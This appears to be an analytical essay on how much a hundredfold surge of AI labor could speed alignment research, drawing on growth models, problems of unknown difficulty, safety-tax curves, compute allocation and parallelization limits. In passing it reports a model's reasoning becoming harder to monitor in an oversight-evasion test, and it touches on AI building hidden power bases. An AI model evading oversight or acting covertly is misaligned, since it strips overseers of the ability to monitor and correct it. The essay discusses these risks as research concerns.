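If a laboratory has tried 100 methods and then tries a hundred times as many, its expected best score rises by 1% when scores have an upper limit. With an exponential tail, it rises by 4.6 points, and any other hundredfold increase would add about the same. With a Pareto tail, it rises tenfold.

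The Pareto case reproduces the production function with λ = 1 and β as the tail exponent. When β is 2, as here, the best score grows with the square root of the number of draws. Kortum shows that only a Pareto distribution makes every breakthrough the same average percentage improvement, however good the existing technique is. For the average absolute improvement to stay constant instead, the distribution must be exponential. Kortum needs the constant percentage to explain why productivity kept growing exponentially while the number of patents per year stayed flat.

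A heavy tail also makes the outcome depend more on luck, so two laboratories that spend the same amount on the same kind of search could get very different results. After 100 draws, 80% of searches end with a best score between 3.8 and 6.9 if the tail is exponential, and between 3.3 and 15.4 if it is Pareto.

The shape of the returns also depends on the unit. Suppose that candidate methods have failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The best of 100 methods fails about 1% of the time, and the best of 10,000 about 0.01% of the time. The success rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, which looks like saturation, but the number of tasks per failure rises a hundredfold. Measured in halvings of the failure rate, the gain is 6.6, which fits a logarithmic law.

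The laboratory also has to find out which method is best. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The distribution in Kortum's model never changes, although he suggests that discoveries might add to general knowledge and so improve later draws. Jones instead treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Ten ingredients make 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty make more than a million. If researchers learn the value of every combination as they add ingredients, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, even when the tail is exponential.

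The returns to a surge therefore depend on what each unit of labor accomplishes. If researchers have to test each combination separately, a hundred times the labor covers fewer than seven extra ingredients, and returns are still logarithmic. If studying an ingredient reveals how it behaves in every combination, a hundred times the labor could cover a hundred times as many ingredients. A theory that predicts which safety methods work well together might therefore raise the returns to a surge more than any amount of additional testing.

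Jones and Kortum also disagree about the evidence. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas even as the number of researchers grows. For evidence, he relied on domestic patent applications, which had shown little trend since the 1920s. Jones points out that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which fits a world of many small improvements better than one of a few large ones.

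### Returns in a young field

If Kortum is right that the number of breakthroughs grows logarithmically whatever the tail looks like, then we can't learn how much discoveries are worth by counting them, as Rescher did. We may still be able to learn how returns change as a field gets older. In the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, where the logarithmic law failed, the data in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* fit a square-root law better, with the number of first-rate contributors growing roughly as the square root of the total workforce.

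Alignment is a young field, so a hundredfold increase in labor might bring ten times as many first-rate contributions. Cotton-Barratt doubts whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. One contributor may matter far more than another, and nobody knows how to count them when the researchers are copies of one model.

An apparent square-root law could also be the early part of a logarithmic curve. In Kortum's model, the expected number of breakthroughs is 2.1 after four draws and 2.9 after ten, close to the square roots of 2 and 3.2. After 100 draws, however, the model gives 5.2 and the square root gives 10. Someone who saw only the first ten draws could easily settle on a square-root law and predict almost twice as many breakthroughs after 100 draws as the model gives.

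Even if young fields follow a square-root law, a surge might quickly make alignment a mature field. If maturity depends on the effort stock, and returns change smoothly from a square root to a logarithm once the stock has grown fivefold, a hundredfold increase in the stock would multiply first-rate output by 5.6 instead of 10. The factor would be 8.1 if the change came only after a twentyfold increase, and 3.3 if the field were already mature. With past growth of 25% a year, a hundredfold surge in the flow would take the stock past the fivefold mark in about two months.

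The nineteenth-century data also support Rescher's claim that the higher the quality of the work counted, the more slowly returns grow. In mathematics, returns were constant or increasing when measured by the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms, but each additional first-rate contributor took more and more input. A surge in alignment research could likewise produce a hundred times as many results but only a few times as many important ones. A laboratory that measured its progress by the number of results would then overestimate that progress many times over.

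## Threshold returns

Under logarithmic and power-law returns, extra effort always brings some extra progress, but some problems yield nothing until they are solved. A mathematical proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem, and a partly working method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors might be useless. Cotton-Barratt models such problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty D, the stock of effort needed to solve it.

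Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems of unknown difficulty include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) and describing human values concretely. Nobody knows how hard these are even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but we can estimate the cost because it repeats a known task many times. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a fixed difficulty D is a simplification, since researchers vary in ability and luck, but he doubts that this changes the results much.

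### How a step becomes a curve

Suppose the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers has spent 5,000 researcher-years on one problem without solving it. If the researchers knew D was 40,000, planning would be easy. A surge with m = 100 would solve the problem in about four months, while doubling the field would take more than 17 years.

Now suppose they only know that D lies somewhere between 5,000 and 50 million, and think it is equally likely to be in each of the four orders of magnitude in that range. Raising the stock tenfold then has a 25% chance of solving the problem, a hundredfold increase has a 50% chance, and a thousandfold increase has a 75% chance. Effort still achieves nothing until the stock reaches D, at which point the problem is solved. But because the researchers don't know D, the chance of success rises smoothly, by about 7.5 percentage points for each doubling of the stock.

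More generally, if D is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next r orders of magnitude, a hundredfold increase in the stock solves the problem with probability 2/r, or with certainty if r is 2 or less.

On average, returns are therefore logarithmic, as they are in a field with many dissimilar problems, but the outcome is much less certain. If a surge gave each of 100 unrelated problems a 50% chance of being solved, it would almost certainly solve between 35 and 65 of them. With a single problem, a laboratory would have a 50% chance of getting all of the benefit and a 50% chance of getting none.

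### The chance that a hundredfold increase is enough

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who has no idea of the problem's scale. Such a person's beliefs should look the same whatever unit of effort they use, and only a power law has that property. Given that the effort so far has failed, D follows a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a, in which the chance that D exceeds k times the current stock of effort is k^(−a). Increasing the stock a hundredfold then succeeds with probability 1 − 100^(−a). The smaller a is, the more likely the problem is to be extremely hard.

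The table shows both models' results for the hypothetical field. At m = 100, the field's stock grows 21-fold in one year and a hundredfold in almost five years. The last column adds a 20% chance that no amount of effort would be enough.

| Beliefs about D | Solved after one year | Solved when stock is 100 times as large | The same, with a 20% chance that the problem is impossible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
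| Even over 2 orders of magnitude | 66% | 100% | 80% |
| Even over 4 | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| Even over 8 | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| Pareto, a = 0.1 | 26% | 37% | 30% |
| Pareto, a = 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Even the lower figures are much better than the odds without a surge. If the field kept growing at its usual 20% a year, its stock would almost triple in those five years. With four orders of magnitude still possible, its chance of success would be 11%, compared with 50% with the surge.

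Cotton-Barratt suggests that we are ignorant of a problem's scale if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. He applies this test to beliefs held before work begins, but a laboratory could still meet it today. If it does, a hundredfold increase has at most a 60% chance of success, because it covers only two tenfold ranges. If the laboratory's beliefs about D follow a Pareto distribution, the limit is 51%. Anyone who gives the surge an 80% chance of success is therefore claiming to know roughly how hard alignment is.

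The two models can give a surge the same chance of success but imply different responses if it fails. A hundredfold increase has a 50% chance of success if beliefs are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, and also under a Pareto distribution with a = 0.15. If the surge fails, the even distribution has only two orders of magnitude left, so another hundredfold increase is certain to work. Under the Pareto distribution, each further hundredfold increase again has a 50% chance. A laboratory that has just failed would have good reason to continue under the even distribution, but under the Pareto distribution it would be no closer to a solution than when it started.

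Failure also makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. In the Global Priorities Project discussion, Cotton-Barratt said that if a problem has probability p of being possible, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if it were certainly possible. The last column of the table applies this rule. With an initial 20% chance of impossibility and a range of four orders of magnitude, a failed hundredfold surge raises the chance that the problem is impossible to 33%. The next hundredfold increase would then have a 67% chance of solving it, instead of 100%.

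Alignment could be "impossible" in the sense that researchers of top human ability can't find a way to build a safe superintelligence, however many of them work on it, even if one could exist. Carlsmith's list of failures includes this one. In that case, more copies of the same model would not help, but a more capable model might.

### When small efforts cannot succeed

If beliefs about the problem's difficulty are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the first month of the surge would have an 11% chance of solving it, and the twelfth month less than 1%. The 11% figure looks too high, because researchers can often see that they are nowhere near a solution. Cotton-Barratt notes that even without knowing how hard fusion is, we can be almost sure that another $100 will not solve it today.

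Some problems require a minimum scale of effort. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Raising the total from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for delivering doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could well have made the difference. Small early sums sometimes help by attracting larger ones, but here the larger sums were obviously coming anyway.

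Alignment might have a minimum scale too, for instance if a laboratory had to test any method on a vast range of tasks before relying on it. Suppose that nothing below 100,000 researcher-years can work, and that D is spread evenly (in orders of magnitude) from there to 50 million. Raising the stock from 5,000 to 500,000 then has a 26% chance of success instead of 50%. After a single year, the surge has brought the stock to 105,000 researcher-years, just past the minimum, so its chance of success by then is less than 1% instead of 33%. A surge half as large would have no chance of success in that year.

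Cotton-Barratt gives a related example of a problem with two parts, one that predictably takes 1,000 units of effort and one that could take anywhere from 1 unit to a million. Spending 1,000 units achieves nothing, spending 2,000 gives a 50% chance of success, and spending 4,000 raises that only to 58%. Returns are approximately logarithmic once the predictable part is small compared with total effort, but they are far from logarithmic around 1,000 units.

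Knowing more about a problem can also make a surge in labor more likely to succeed. His other example is a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that is certain to work after 100,000 units, so the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. A field that had already spent 1,000 units would reach that total with a hundredfold increase and be certain to succeed. Nobody has shown that alignment has such a solution.

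### Several parts that must all be solved

Alignment may require several solutions at once. Suppose it has five parts, and the total research each one needs is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere, on a log scale, between 1 and 10,000 times what has been done so far. If a surge multiplies the accumulated research on every part by a hundred, each part has a 50% chance of being solved, but the chance of solving all five is about 3%.

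A laboratory can do better by moving researchers from the parts they finish to the ones that remain. In the best case, four parts turn out to be easy and the fifth gets almost all the labor, nearly 500 times what it started with. Even so, the chance of solving all five is at most 14%. The chance of success also depends on how the parts are related. It is 50% again if one insight would solve all of them, and 97% if any one of the five would be enough by itself.

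Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question can contain almost all of a problem's difficulty, so progress on the others helps very little. A laboratory that has solved four parts out of five may therefore wrongly think it is nearly finished. In alignment, the difficult sub-question could well be one of the conceptual questions that Carlsmith expects to be hardest to automate.

### A prior without data

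None of these probabilities comes from data about alignment. Assuming that r is 4 gives 50% and assuming that it is 8 gives 25%, and the model provides no way to choose between them. Cotton-Barratt recommends the even distribution mainly because it is easy to use. He expects real beliefs to follow a smooth curve with a single peak, but thinks the approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of 2 in the middle of the range. He also finds it easier to judge how many orders of magnitude are plausible than to judge the Pareto shape parameter, which has no obvious intuitive meaning.

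One reader asked whether any set of solved problems had actually followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not really defending the distribution, and pointed to earlier work by Fallenstein and Mennen, who had proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. He had hoped to estimate the shape parameter from a very broad class of solved problems. Such an estimate would probably be too optimistic for alignment, because it would leave out every problem that people tried and failed to solve.

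Both models also assume that people recognize success. Suppose reviewers always accept a real solution but also accept a false one 10% of the time. If the surge had a 50% chance of success, a solution that passes review is real with probability 91%. If the surge had a 25% chance, the probability falls to 77%. A laboratory that expected alignment to be harder should therefore trust an apparent solution less and spend more of its labor on checking.

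### A threshold that moves

So far we have assumed that D stays fixed while researchers work. But the same AI labor also produces more capable systems, which may be harder to make safe.

Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats the safety a technology requires as a function of its capability. For some problems, the requirement levels off once someone finds a solution, as with fire-resistant materials, which still work in much larger buildings than their inventors envisioned. For others, such as computer security, it keeps rising because each advance in infrastructure gives attackers new openings. Many problems have elements of both. Individual security flaws, for example, often have clean solutions, but new flaws keep appearing.

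The earlier probabilities still apply if alignment is like fire-resistant materials, where D stays fixed, but they are too high if it is like computer security, where D rises as capabilities improve. If capability progress raises D tenfold while a surge raises the alignment stock a hundredfold, the stock grows only tenfold relative to D. With four orders of magnitude still possible for D, the chance of success is then 25% instead of 50%. If D also rises a hundredfold, the surge brings alignment no closer to success.

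Recent evidence is mixed on whether requirements rise with capability. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor, so checking its behavior may take more work.

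Cotton-Barratt calls the necessary ratio of safety investment to capability investment the *safety tax*. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only a constant amount. He expects the tax to peak between these stages, when people also have to fund the safety research that is still unfinished. He thinks a peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak would also be harder to manage than a gradual one.

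Because safety is a matter of degree, he draws a separate curve for each level of acceptable risk, and expects the curves to be far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Under the even distribution, going from a 50% chance of success to 90% takes 2.5 times as much total effort if D could lie anywhere within a single order of magnitude, and 40 times as much if it could lie anywhere within four.

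In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He argues that systems roughly as smart as humans would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory of alignment. Between these stages, AI might automate capability research far more thoroughly than safety research, which would raise the tax, or the reverse, which would lower it.

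He expects capability research to come first because capabilities are easier to measure, and because recognizing a safe direction for research may take philosophical competence that capability research doesn't need. He expects both differences to fade as systems come to understand safety well enough to judge it without simple metrics. Will Aldred, who commented on the essay, was less hopeful. He gave only a 30 to 40% chance that superintelligence, even if it was trying to do what people wanted, would be philosophically competent without a special effort by developers.

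Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only a weaker kind of competence, namely skill at answering complex factual questions that people can't yet test directly. One such question is whether an AI system would do something its users would regard as terrible if they were better informed. Developers could train for this skill on small artificial problems whose answers they already know. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to real problems, and Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident about his overall picture.

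### The same surge in both fields

Suppose AI increases the labor in both capability and alignment research a hundredfold. If the crowding exponent is 0.75 for capability research and 0.5 for alignment research, where more of the work may have to happen in sequence, then capability research becomes about 32 times as fast and alignment research ten times as fast.

If both kept up these speeds for a year, capabilities would advance by 32 ordinary years and alignment by ten. If each ordinary year of capability progress required one ordinary year of alignment progress, and alignment had been just keeping up, it would end its most productive year ever about 22 ordinary years behind. The surge would also shorten the dangerous period when the safety tax peaks. A peak that would have lasted ten years at the ordinary pace would be over in less than four months, and alignment would make only about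 three ordinary years of progress in that time.

The exponents are guesses. Over a year, alignment research would slow from its starting speed, while capability research might accelerate by adding to its own labor. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three subfields of AI research and get a crowding exponent of 1.40 and a difficulty exponent of 1.01. With those values and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation.

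Those estimates are very uncertain. Taken literally, a crowding exponent of 1.40 means a hundredfold increase in labor would make research about 630 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that their model may not hold for such large amounts of labor. They also note that computing power grew rapidly over the period behind the estimates, so it may account for some of the progress credited to research.

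### Developers can choose how to divide the labor

The example assumes that each field receives the same increase, but companies decide where their AI labor goes. Cotton-Barratt expects this choice to matter most at the stage of strong superintelligence, when AI can automate nearly every kind of research. Companies can already make this choice to some extent.

Suppose a company devotes 6% of its research to safety, as Anthropic did in its July sample week, and all the rest to advancing capabilities. If its total research labor rises a hundredfold and the split stays the same, alignment research runs at 10 times its ordinary speed and capability research at 32 times. If the company raises the safety share to 35%, both run at about 24 times. Capability research loses only a quarter of its speed, while alignment research becomes more than twice as fast, because its original share was so small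 that the transfer gives it almost six times as much labor.

This result depends heavily on alignment's crowding exponent. If the exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the company must put 89% of its labor into safety to keep the two fields level, and both then run at only about six times their ordinary speeds. Because extra labor helps alignment so little in this case, most of the adjustment has to come from slowing capability research.

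The company could also let capabilities run ahead and pause later. After a year at the original division, alignment is about 22 ordinary years behind. It would need just over two years to catch up at ten times its ordinary speed, or just over six months if all the company's research labor moved to alignment. The six-month estimate assumes that researchers trained to improve capabilities, human or AI, would be equally useful in alignment. Anthropic wants the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research can keep up, according to The Decoder.

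Safety labor need not take computing power from capability research, because AI companies could also take it from serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that begins with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Halving the capability share delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid development by only 4.1 months, because research speed in this model depends on the square root of computing power and the total supply keeps growing. The delay also has a drawback, since the company spends longer with each generation of dangerous systems.

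Taking the computing power from customers avoids that delay. In one of Gan's scenarios, doing this and using more of it for safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures follow from risk judgments that the model takes as given, so they are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of computing power, not on the amount, so in the baseline version, multiplying the computing power for all three uses by a hundred would not speed up safety learning. This assumption is much more pessimistic than an exponent of 0.5, and it means that only the division of labor matters.

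Companies have promised before to change how they divide their computing power. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum user ptd (2026) proposes tying safety's share to capability. Safety would receive 25% once models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the share would keep rising after that. The 25% is based on the share of construction costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety, which is a loose analogy. ptd concedes that 25% is not enough, but presents it as something companies might accept.

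Competition makes the choice harder, because a company that slows down may be overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms are at risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is high enough, both hold back out of self-interest. If it is low, they race, and if it is intermediate, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

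Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. But when risk rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

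Firms are therefore more likely to hold back if they can check on each other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic expects that division to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log its workloads so that outsiders can verify the division. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. They argue that basic logging would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%.

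## How much of a hundredfold increase in AI copies becomes useful research

A company that moves its AI labor into alignment will not necessarily get research in proportion to the number of copies. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, experiments need computing power beyond what runs the copies, and someone has to divide up the work and combine the results.

### Steps that have to wait

*Serial depth* is the part of research whose steps must wait for earlier steps, however many researchers there are. Nobody can interpret an experiment before it has finished, or use its result to design the next one. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, shows how much this matters. If a share s of the work is serial and N times as many workers divide the rest among themselves, the work goes faster by a factor of

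1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose 10% of a project is serial. With a hundred times the labor, the serial part still takes 10% of the original time and the rest takes 0.9%, so the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even unlimited labor could not make it more than ten times as fast. If only 1% of the work is serial, a hundredfold increase in labor makes the project about 50 times as fast.

| Serial share | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
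|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In a field with logarithmic returns and past growth of 25% a year, a year of research at 9.2 times the usual speed produces just under five years of ordinary progress, compared with 13 years of progress at a hundred times the usual speed. Here too, doubling the staff would not reveal the limit. If a tenth of the work is serial, doubling the staff makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a power law fitted to that result would predict that a hundredfold increase makes it 53 times as fast, rather than 9.2.

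Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that alignment needs a lot of serial work. In his toy example, the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which adding people doesn't shorten.

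Forty researchers could finish all of this in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand researchers would finish the parallel work 20 years earlier, but they would still need 25 years for the long pieces. Soares concludes that calendar time is worth more than parallel labor. If the field had 26 years, losing two would be fatal, even if it got all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

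The serial work he has in mind is mostly conceptual, such as finding the right terms for thinking about minds and goals. He cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often build on subtly mistaken concepts until a new generation replaces them, and that alignment may need several such rounds. By contrast, many people can work in parallel on observing how current AI systems behave. These examples make it plausible that some breakthroughs need long serial thought, but they don't show that alignment depends on such a breakthrough.

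Chan and colleagues expect each generation of AI systems to make the research workforce faster and smarter as well as larger. A system that thought 25 times as fast as a person could finish Soares's long pieces of work in a year. The field also wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of people to grow up, although an AI system trained on the existing literature might inherit its mistaken concepts.

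Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Suppose a hundredfold increase in labor consists of ten times as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, and 10% of the work is serial. If all of the serial work is thinking, research goes 53 times as fast. If half of the serial work is waiting, research goes 16 times as fast, and if all of it is waiting, 9.2 times as fast.

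The longest waits are probably for training runs, which can take three months or more, so at most four can be done in a row in a year. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as repeatedly improving a model after its main training or finding methods that need less training. They found no direct evidence on how much long processes would slow AI research.

People may be another slow step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, with human judgment as the serial part. In this model, an agent can't infer what its user wants in a fixed share of decisions, so the user has to specify those and check the output. Errors also build up over many steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

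Liang's simulations include two agents that both need instructions for three decisions in ten. With the weaker agent, people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a more accurate one that catches most of its own errors, they spend 0.36. The same people could therefore direct only 2.3 times as much work with the better agent, even if they had unlimited copies of it. The simulations illustrate Liang's assumptions rather than test them, and an agent that learned its users' intentions during a task could exceed this limit. But a laboratory doesn't yet know whether it can trust the systems doing alignment research, so it has a particular reason to keep people checking their work.

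### Computing power for experiments

A hundred times as many researchers can't run a hundred times as many experiments on the same chips, but they can plan each experiment more carefully or learn more from small ones. How much this helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is 0, the company needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver per bus.

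Let L be labor and K the computing power available for experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels. If they have equal weights, research output is

(½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

which becomes √(KL) when σ is 1. The table shows how many times output rises.

| σ | Labor doubles | Labor rises a hundredfold | Labor rises a hundredfold, half the computing power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
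| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 29 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 35 | 34 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law with half of the work serial, so no amount of labor can more than double the output. When σ is 1 or more, output has no upper limit. The last column matters because the copies run on chips. If a laboratory moves half its chips from experiments to running a hundred times as many researchers, it gains nothing when σ is 0.5 but keeps nearly all of the gain when σ is 2.

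Labor could well grow faster than the capacity for experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of copies a company can run would rise a hundredfold in two years. But better software does not increase the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, because it makes the experiments and those models more powerful in the same proportion.

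Published values of σ for AI research differ widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 in its main model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated 2.58, at which a hundredfold increase in labor would multiply output by 35. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages.

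However, larger models may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

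How much useful research the extra copies produce depends heavily on whether small experiments predict how large models behave. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-scale experiment would use. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger ones. This is a particular problem for alignment if the most important failures appear only in the most capable systems. Much other alignment work, such as studying the internal computations of an existing model, needs no large training run.

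*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and proposes an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But their answers may not help much unless σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, is very low. Doubling labor alone would increase progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could reliably tell those gains apart.

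### Dividing the work among copies

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only as far as a laboratory can split the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make at least twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing new.

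Standard growth models include some duplication through the crowding exponent λ, but they still allow progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore treats the means of dividing, coordinating and combining research as a separate input, which he calls *parallelization technology*. The scarcer input, whether this technology or researchers, limits useful effort.

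Suppose a laboratory uses AI copies to go from 1,000 researchers to 100,000, but can keep only 5,000 usefully busy. Its effective labor rises only fivefold. If better tools double that limit every year, the laboratory will need more than four years to use all 100,000. A power law with λ = 0.75 would instead predict that research immediately becomes 32 times as fast.

Trammell uses this model to ask whether automated AI research would keep accelerating as better AI systems enlarged their own workforce. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models hold and his limit has no effect. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without bound, but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making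 it rise indefinitely.

An alignment surge that stops at a hundredfold increase depends on how many copies the laboratory can coordinate when they arrive and how quickly it can raise that number, rather than on that feedback loop. Nobody knows either figure for alignment research, although experiments have begun to measure how much agents achieve when more of them work on one task.

Experience with human organizations suggests that coordination could be a serious problem. Liang cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases communication overhead quadratically. A team of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs of members, while a team a hundred times larger has about five billion, or ten thousand times as many.

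AI copies would avoid some of these problems. They can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of education or a period of settling in, and can share code, experiment logs and other records. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. If 100,000 copies each wrote one page of results a day, no copy could keep up by reading everything, so the laboratory would still need a good way to decide who reads what.

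The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to share mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding the right approach. If their chances are independent, 100 copies have a 63% chance of finding it and 1,000 copies are almost certain to. But if there is a 50% chance that all copies share a blind spot that hides the right approach, adding copies cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since they can train copies in different ways.

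Poor coordination slows research less when some of the work is serial. If a tenth of the work is serial, a hundredfold increase in copies makes research 9.2 times as fast when every copy does useful work, and 8.5 times as fast when half of them do nothing useful. A laboratory in that position would gain little by coordinating its copies better and much more by shortening the serial steps.

### Better researchers or more of them

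Treating AI progress as a growing number of human-level researchers may leave out the most important possibility, that some ideas could be beyond any number of such researchers. A system that had absorbed the whole scientific literature might easily make discoveries that no person would ever reach, and data on human teams could not show how many such discoveries exist.

Economic models can still convert researchers' ability into an equivalent number of researchers. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more able speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, the same as having three times as many researchers. If each further standard deviation also adds a factor of 1.5, a tenfold speedup takes 5.7 standard deviations, equivalent in the model to about 500 times as many researchers. The estimated speedup can be correct even if 500 times as many ordinary researchers could never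 achieve it. But the estimate assumes that each further gain in ability is worth as much as the last, and there is no data to test this assumption far above the human range.

Ability also affects which tasks AI can do. The economist Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes efficiency, which provides more AI labor per chip, from capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If those tasks behave like serial work and make up 10% of the total, a hundred times the AI labor makes research 9.2 times as fast. A more capable system that cut their share to 5% would raise the speedup to 17 times, while ten times as many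 copies of the original system would raise it only to 9.9.

Recent measurements suggest that AI systems already have good judgment about at least some experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines "research taste" as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark covers only design and interpretation. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model described experiments and a separate coding agent ran them one at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts had the same budgets and the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

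The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about 30 times the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

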